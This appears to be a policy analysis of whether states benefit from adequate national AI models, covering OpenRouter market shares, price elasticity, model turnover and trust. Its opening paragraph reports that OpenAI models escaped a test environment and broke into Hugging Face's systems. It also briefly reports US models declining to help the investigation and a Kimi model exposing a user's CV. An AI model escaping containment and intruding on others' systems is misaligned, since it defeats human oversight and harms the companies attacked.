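An adequate model that the user controls can be more useful than a better one that refuses the task. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2 because safeguards had made American frontier models decline to help.

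Using a foreign model carries a different risk. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a November report that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. The committee wants an American alternative, but its warning still gives governments good reason to test any model's security themselves before giving it access to tax records or military plans.

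The side with the best model doesn't always win in cybersecurity. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI-assisted attacks so far have relied on familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and outdated software. A government can fix those without a frontier model. It also has to install updates quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. This cost about $1,000 for each of six releases.

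A government gains most from the best model when searching for unknown flaws in its systems. UK AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. If a closed model can find a flaw in January and an open one cannot find it until July, a government with the closed model has six months to repair its systems. A government that uses only open models learns of the flaw no sooner than attackers who download the same models.

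There is little public evidence on what limits armed forces' use of AI. According to Huxiu, *Red Lines*, a 2026 CNAS report on Chinese AI, judges that China's leading models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that energy use and slow responses have kept the armed forces from deploying them widely. This suggests that adoption is a bigger obstacle than model quality, although the report is an American think tank's view of a rival's forces. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was also about what the military could use a model for, not how good it was.

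If adoption is the main obstacle, an army might gain more from training, secure computers and models small enough to run in the field than from a model that scores a few points higher on a benchmark. That could change once several armies use AI widely, because having a better model than an opponent would then matter more.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping open-weight models as a backup, and they consider these models more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume. A stored copy gives a state a minimum level of ability that no foreign government can take away, but it doesn't make the state equal to an opponent that has the newest closed model.

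## What buyers of AI models choose and pay for

If an adequate model is enough for most work, buyers who can choose freely should mostly pick cheap models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where switching models is very easy, cheap models now process most of the text, though the expensive American models still do very well in terms of spending.

### Who buys through OpenRouter

OpenRouter sells access to hundreds of models through one interface. Developers pay each model's posted price plus a fee of about 5.5 percent. They can switch models by changing a name in their code, so OpenRouter is a good place to see what they prefer when nothing ties them to a supplier.

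It is a poorer guide to the market as a whole. Most of its customers are app developers, many of them at startups. Zhang and colleagues point out that it leaves out large companies with negotiated contracts and AI developers' own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. It also leaves out organisations that run open models on their own computers, as a government worried about sovereignty would probably do.

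OpenRouter is also small. According to Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, its annualized revenue was about $140 million in July 2026. With a 5.5 percent fee, that implies its customers were spending about $2.5 billion a year on models, less than 4 percent of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

### Shares of tokens and shares of spending

Chinese open models' share of OpenRouter's weekly tokens rose from as little as 1.2 percent in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025, according to *State of AI*, a study by OpenRouter and the venture capital firm a16z. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) shows that by mid-April 2026 they had more than half of the tokens of the nine largest developers. By August, Chinese models had more than 60 percent of all traffic, according to Minevich's *The AI 'death zone' is here* (2026). American companies used them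 for 58 percent of their tokens in mid-July.

The table gives estimates from Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets*, for the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All tokens on OpenRouter | Closed models of the four US labs | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 trillion | 0.34 trillion | 64% |
| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 trillion | 4.61 trillion | 62% |
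| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 trillion | 13.19 trillion | 23% |

The American labs kept their share throughout 2025 and then lost almost two-thirds of it in six months. Yet customers used nearly three times as many of the labs' tokens in July 2026 as in January. Use of the Chinese models grew mostly through new work, and little of it came from the labs' existing business.

Token counts also exaggerate how much useful work the cheap models do. Kimi K3 wrote about 130 million tokens to complete a standard set of tests, compared with a median of 63 million for other models, so moving the same job to K3 could roughly double the token count. Dataconomy reports that free promotions raised the token total for MiniMax's M2.5. In 2025, more than half of open-model use was for role-play and storytelling, which is little evidence of how well the models would suit a tax office.

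Spending looks very different. Minevich reports that Anthropic had only about 12 percent of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the money spent there. If so, an average Anthropic token brought in about seven times as much as an average token from anyone else:

(50 / 12) / (50 / 88) ≈ 7.3

Minevich is an investor and does not name the analysis behind the split. Other estimates at least point in the same direction. Figures for one day in August in Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) imply that Amazon's service for Claude models earned about $6.70 per million tokens, compared with $2.50 for OpenAI's own service.

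A national model could therefore become popular without earning much. If it processed 12 percent of the tokens and charged the average price of all providers except Anthropic, it would receive about 7 percent of the spending. That might satisfy a government that wanted people to use its model, but it would not satisfy one that hoped to fund the next model from sales.

### What larger companies buy

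Large companies have been much slower to adopt Chinese models. In a mid-2025 survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2025), Anthropic accounted for 32 percent of companies' use of language models, OpenAI for 25 percent and Google for 20 percent. DeepSeek accounted for 1 percent, compared with 20 percent at its peak on OpenRouter around the same time. Open models' share among the surveyed companies fell from 19 percent at the end of 2024 to 13 percent, according to heise's *Changing of the guard*.

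A later survey, a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, found that OpenAI received about 56 percent of what large companies spent on models, and that 44 percent of these companies used Anthropic's models in production. Both surveys come from investors in AI companies, and Menlo owns shares in Anthropic. Both also predate the surge in Chinese models in 2026, so large companies' choices may have changed since.

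Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts business spending on AI deployment at $177 billion, more than four times the previous year's figure.

A small number of companies account for much of the heavy spending on AI. The top 1 percent of US businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee on AI in July 2026, more than 600 times what a typical company spent, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026). This gap affects which companies will find it worthwhile to switch to a cheaper model. If a typical company with 100 employees cut its AI bill by 90 percent, it would save about $1,100 a month, which might not cover the staff time needed to test a new model. A company of the same size in the top 1 percent would save $666,000 a month.

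Some heavy users have moved to cheaper models. Chan and O'Brien report that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was switching to Chinese models to cut costs. The technology executive Curt Meinhold told them that more than 90 percent of users don't need Anthropic's best models and that "we need something good enough."

Buyers can also save money without leaving the American labs. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, wrote in October that cheaper and more efficient models were holding down companies' AI spending and would threaten OpenAI's and Anthropic's growth (Kharazian (2026), *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions*). Spending by Ramp's customers still reached a new peak that month, but only 1.65 percent higher than in September (Kharazian (2026), *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). If a national project based its prices on what the labs charge today,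 the labs could be charging much less by the time its model was ready.

### What buyers did as prices fell

The most detailed study of prices, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), covers 2025. It combined data from OpenRouter with records of how companies used models on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Across the 152 models it compared, open ones cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with the same test scores. After adjusting for a model's age and other features, the estimated discount was 85 to 89 percent.

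Despite such a large discount, open models did not win most of the market, which suggests that test scores don't capture everything buyers want. Demirer and colleagues write that the share of open models stayed below 30 percent, although in their weekly data it rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent in December. They suggest that the scores miss real differences in ability, or that buyers worry about privacy, support and reputation. Both explanations are plausible, especially since open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones.

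Open models lost their gains in late 2025 largely to Grok Code Fast 1, a fast and cheap programming model from xAI. This shows a risk for a state that plans to compete on price, because a private lab can also release a cheap model and can spend much more on promoting it.

Buyers mostly used falling prices to get better models. The lowest price for a model at the level of the original GPT-4 fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, yet the average price customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025. Over the same year, the score of the model that produced the median token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on a combined index of tests. This is evidence against the idea that most users settle on a good-enough model and keep the savings.

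But most buyers used models well below the frontier. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, while 90 percent of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. Models used for programming had an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for work on search-engine rankings and $0.17 for translation. These differences fit the earlier idea that tasks have different thresholds, as long as the thresholds can rise.

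In the Azure data, established companies appear to shop around much less than OpenRouter's customers do. In mid-2025, slightly more than half of these companies used a single model in a given month. Most of the others gave more than 90 percent of their work to one model, so they were probably only trying out alternatives. A national project could easily get such companies to try its model, but becoming their main supplier would be much harder.

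### Why two studies disagree about price

Economists measure buyers' sensitivity to price by elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 1.11. *State of AI* found that a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, an elasticity of about 0.06. Both studies used data from the same marketplace but compared different things.

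*State of AI* compared different models without adjusting for quality. Better models usually cost more and attract more users, which hides the effect of price. Suppose a premium model costs ten times as much as a basic one. With an elasticity of 1.1, the price difference alone would give the basic model 10^1.1, or about 12.6, times as much use. If the premium model's quality makes it 11 times as attractive, the basic model gets only 12.6 / 11, or about 1.14, times as much use. An estimate based only on price and use would then give an elasticity of log₁₀ 1.14, or about 0.06, as if buyers hardly cared about price.

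Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that host the same open model, so that model quality is identical. They also adjusted for lasting differences between hosts and for daily changes in demand for each model. Without any adjustment for the model, their estimate was only 0.55.

The result is also an imperfect guide for a national project, because a state would want to know how many customers it could attract with a cheaper but somewhat worse model. The result measures switching between hosts, which is easier than switching between models, so the elasticity between hosts should be higher. OpenRouter also chooses the host automatically for many customers, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from its software rather than from customers' decisions.

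Zhang and colleagues come closest to answering this. They compared different models while holding capability, speed and several other features constant. Their main estimate of the elasticity is about 0.7, and other methods give values up to about 2. They also found that a model one standard deviation more capable than another, which is about how far the frontier advances in a year, gets about 15 times as much use at the same price.

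These estimates give a rough idea of the discount that a late model needs. To get as much use as a frontier model, a model that is *d* standard deviations behind has to be cheaper by a factor of

*e*^(2.74 · *d* / λ)

where 2.74 is the estimated effect of capability and λ measures sensitivity to price.

| Delay | If λ = 2 | If λ = 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times cheaper | 8 times cheaper |
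| 12 months | 4 times cheaper | 60 times cheaper |

If open models cost about a tenth as much as closed ones, the discount makes up for a six-month lag under either estimate, but for a full year's lag only if buyers are very sensitive to price. This helps explain how Chinese models could account for so many tokens while staying months behind. It also suggests that a national model a year behind the frontier would have trouble competing on an open market even at a very low price. The calculation treats all customers as valuing capability equally, so it would be too pessimistic about lagging models for simple tasks.

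### How quickly a model loses its customers

On OpenRouter, a typical frontier model version loses half its share of revenue within 12 weeks and 96 percent within a year, according to the spending estimates cited earlier. Customers leave because a better model has arrived. The older model hasn't changed, and its price usually hasn't either.

To find out where the customers went, Zhang and colleagues used a stable comparison group: models that were at least 26 weeks old and whose prices had not changed. They assumed that these models were no longer becoming more or less attractive, so a fall in their combined share meant that the alternatives had improved. They then divided each version's losses among the models that had gained.

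Newer models from rival developers took about four-fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer models took between a tenth and a third, depending on how closely customers regard them as substitutes. Price cuts on older models had almost no effect. The figure for rivals depends on the comparison group. It stays between 76 and 90 percent when the minimum age is 12 to 45 weeks, but falls to 53 percent at 52 weeks, when few suitable models are left.

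The decline also happened within individual apps. A new frontier version typically became one of an app's ten most-used models one week after it reached OpenRouter, so the developers of these apps were replacing their models.

Zhang and colleagues' theory predicts that a version loses share at a yearly rate of

θ · (1 − *s*) · *g*

where θ is the effect of capability on demand, *s* is the version's current share and *g* is how fast its rivals improve. For a typical frontier version, this is 2.74 × 0.984 × 1.03, or about 2.8, which would leave it with *e*^(−2.8), or 6 percent, of its original share after a year. The actual figure is about 4 percent.

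The decline is much slower for some uses than others. The last column gives rough estimates of how much more use a model gets if it is one standard deviation more capable.

| Use | Share of tokens | Time to lose half its share | Effect of higher capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 50.7% | 9 weeks | 21 times |
| Science | 10.3% | 15 weeks | 6 times |
| Role-play | 9.7% | 29 weeks | 9 times |
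| Finance | 2.5% | 19 weeks | 9 times |
| Legal work | 0.9% | 22 weeks | 5 times |
| Translation | 0.9% | No decline | 6 times |
| Health | 0.8% | 38 weeks | 5 times |
| Trivia | 0.1% | 37 weeks | 2 times |

Translation is partly a special case because customers keep adopting a model for most of its first year, which hides the later decline. After its peak, a frontier version's share of translation also falls, but only by about 1 percent a week.

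Health, legal work and translation are closer to what a government does than programming is, and customers in these fields stay with a model longer. This is encouraging for a national project that aims to serve hospitals and courts. But these three uses together make up less than 3 percent of the tokens, so a project that concentrated on them would give up most of this market.

Dollar sales fell much less than market shares because OpenRouter was growing fast. The typical frontier version still on sale a year later earned only about 8 percent less than it had shortly after launch. A national project shouldn't count on such growth. If OpenRouter had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's total revenue, the typical version's sales would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent.

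A developer has little time to recover what a model cost. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with a 60 percent profit margin and growth similar to the large labs', a version must reach annualized sales of 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost within about a month of launch. For a model that cost $500 million, that is $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion a year. A state can accept a loss, but it would face a similar one with each new version.

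After a successful release, a developer's lead in capability, which comes from what it has learned, shrinks by about 40 to 50 percent a year, much more slowly than the share of any single version. This gives a state a reason to value a team that can keep building models over the first model it produces.

A model that is merely adequate at launch may also find it harder to keep users. *State of AI* found that about 40 percent of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in their fifth month. No group of Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 4 Maverick users had nearly as high a retention rate, which the study attributes to these models being only "good enough" when they entered the market. DeepSeek partly contradicts this explanation, since some of its users left, tried other models and came back.

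### How investors reacted to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Stock markets fell after the releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, but different companies lost the most each time. Taboga compares price changes over a few days around each release.

| | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
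| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | No data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | No data | −35.1% |

DeepSeek's R1 cost about a twenty-seventh as much per token as OpenAI's o1-preview, and DeepSeek reported a very low training cost. Nvidia's quarterly revenue still rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later, as cheaper tokens led people to use many more of them. Investors seem to have concluded from R1 that AI would need fewer chips, which has been wrong so far.

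K3 was much less of a bargain. Running a standard set of tests on it cost 57 percent less than on Claude Fable 5, but more than three times as much as on Zhipu's GLM-5.2. It was also less than half as fast as Fable 5. Taboga thinks investors saw K3 as one more nearly top-quality model at roughly the usual price, which was worst for companies selling similar models.

Zhipu and MiniMax had little to sell besides their models. Alibaba and Tencent also develop models, but their cloud services, apps and existing customers gave them other ways to make money, and their shares hardly moved. Contracts that track the future value of OpenAI and Anthropic, both still private, fell by 5.0 and 1.8 percent respectively. A new state laboratory would be more like Zhipu than Alibaba, because it would have a model but few established products.

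This evidence is only suggestive. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods, and in July 2026 there was also a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed conflict between the United States and Iran. There are no figures for Zhipu or MiniMax in January 2025, so we can't tell whether R1 would have hurt them as badly. Share prices also reflect what investors expect, and customers may behave differently.

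### Distribution, capacity and trust

Taboga explains the labs' resilience by arguing that most customers buy a service that includes more than the model. A programmer who pays for Claude Code also gets software that lets the model read files, run tests and recover from errors. Other services add a search engine or connections to a company's databases. Publishing a model's parameters does not provide customers with these additions.

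The labs also benefit from switching costs, since a customer that leaves may have to rewrite its instructions, rebuild its tests and reconnect its internal systems. Taboga cites an estimate that moving more work to open models would have saved the world economy about $25 billion a year in 2025, so users were giving up large savings by staying. The American labs later lost share on OpenRouter, which shows that customers can move quickly when switching is easy.

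Serving capacity can limit sales of even a very popular model, as it did when Moonshot paused new subscriptions to K3. Most of the companies that suddenly wanted K3 could not run such a large model themselves.

For banks, hospitals and public bodies, trust may matter more than quality or price. They need to know where their data goes and to have a supplier they can hold liable if something goes wrong. Chinese companies have more trouble earning that trust because Chinese law can require them to cooperate with the country's intelligence services. In 2026, an earlier version of Kimi, a Chinese model, showed a user's CV to a stranger.

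American labs have lost some trust as well. GLM-5.2 came out shortly after US export controls took Anthropic's best models offline. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-testing company Arena, told Chan and O'Brien that restricting an American model can immediately create an opening for a Chinese one.

The history of free software supports Taboga's argument. When open-source programs spread in the 1990s, many software companies feared losing their business. Some did, but others earned money from support, security and cloud services built around the free programs. Most customers lacked the engineers to use the source code directly and were willing to pay a company that had them.

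### What a state-backed model would need besides its parameters

A state that wants people to use its model has to plan for the service around it from the start. It needs enough chips to answer requests at busy times while other chips train the next model. If South Korea used all 10,000 of its planned Vera Rubin chips for training, for example, it would have to find others to run the finished model for users.

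Publishing the parameters could help with this. In late 2025, at least ten companies hosted each of 14 open models on OpenRouter, and they competed on price. A government could let such companies serve its model and spend its own money on research. But they would host it only if customers wanted it, and the quality of service would vary. Demirer and colleagues found that some hosts ran the same model more than five times as fast as others, so a government might want to set minimum standards for any host that serves public bodies.

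The model would also need to be built into products people already use, such as the software doctors use to write notes. A state has an advantage with its own ministries because it decides what they buy. It has much less influence over private companies, which would compare its coding tools with Claude Code and its chatbot with ChatGPT. The state would probably do better to work with domestic software firms than to build all of these products itself.

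Frequent updates would be just as important. About 11 new models in the top tenth for capability appear on OpenRouter each year, and a leading version faces a comparable new rival more often than once every two weeks. A ministry that has carefully tested a model may be glad to keep it longer, but a programmer probably won't wait for a project that releases one model a year.

State backing can make a model easier to trust at home, where the government can promise to keep data in the country and accept legal responsibility for failures. Abroad, it may make the model harder to trust. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted similar restrictions that July, although DeepSeek had no state shareholder at the time. Foreign buyers would have more reason to worry about a model that a government had paid for and directed.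 They might still accept one that they could check for themselves and run on their own computers.
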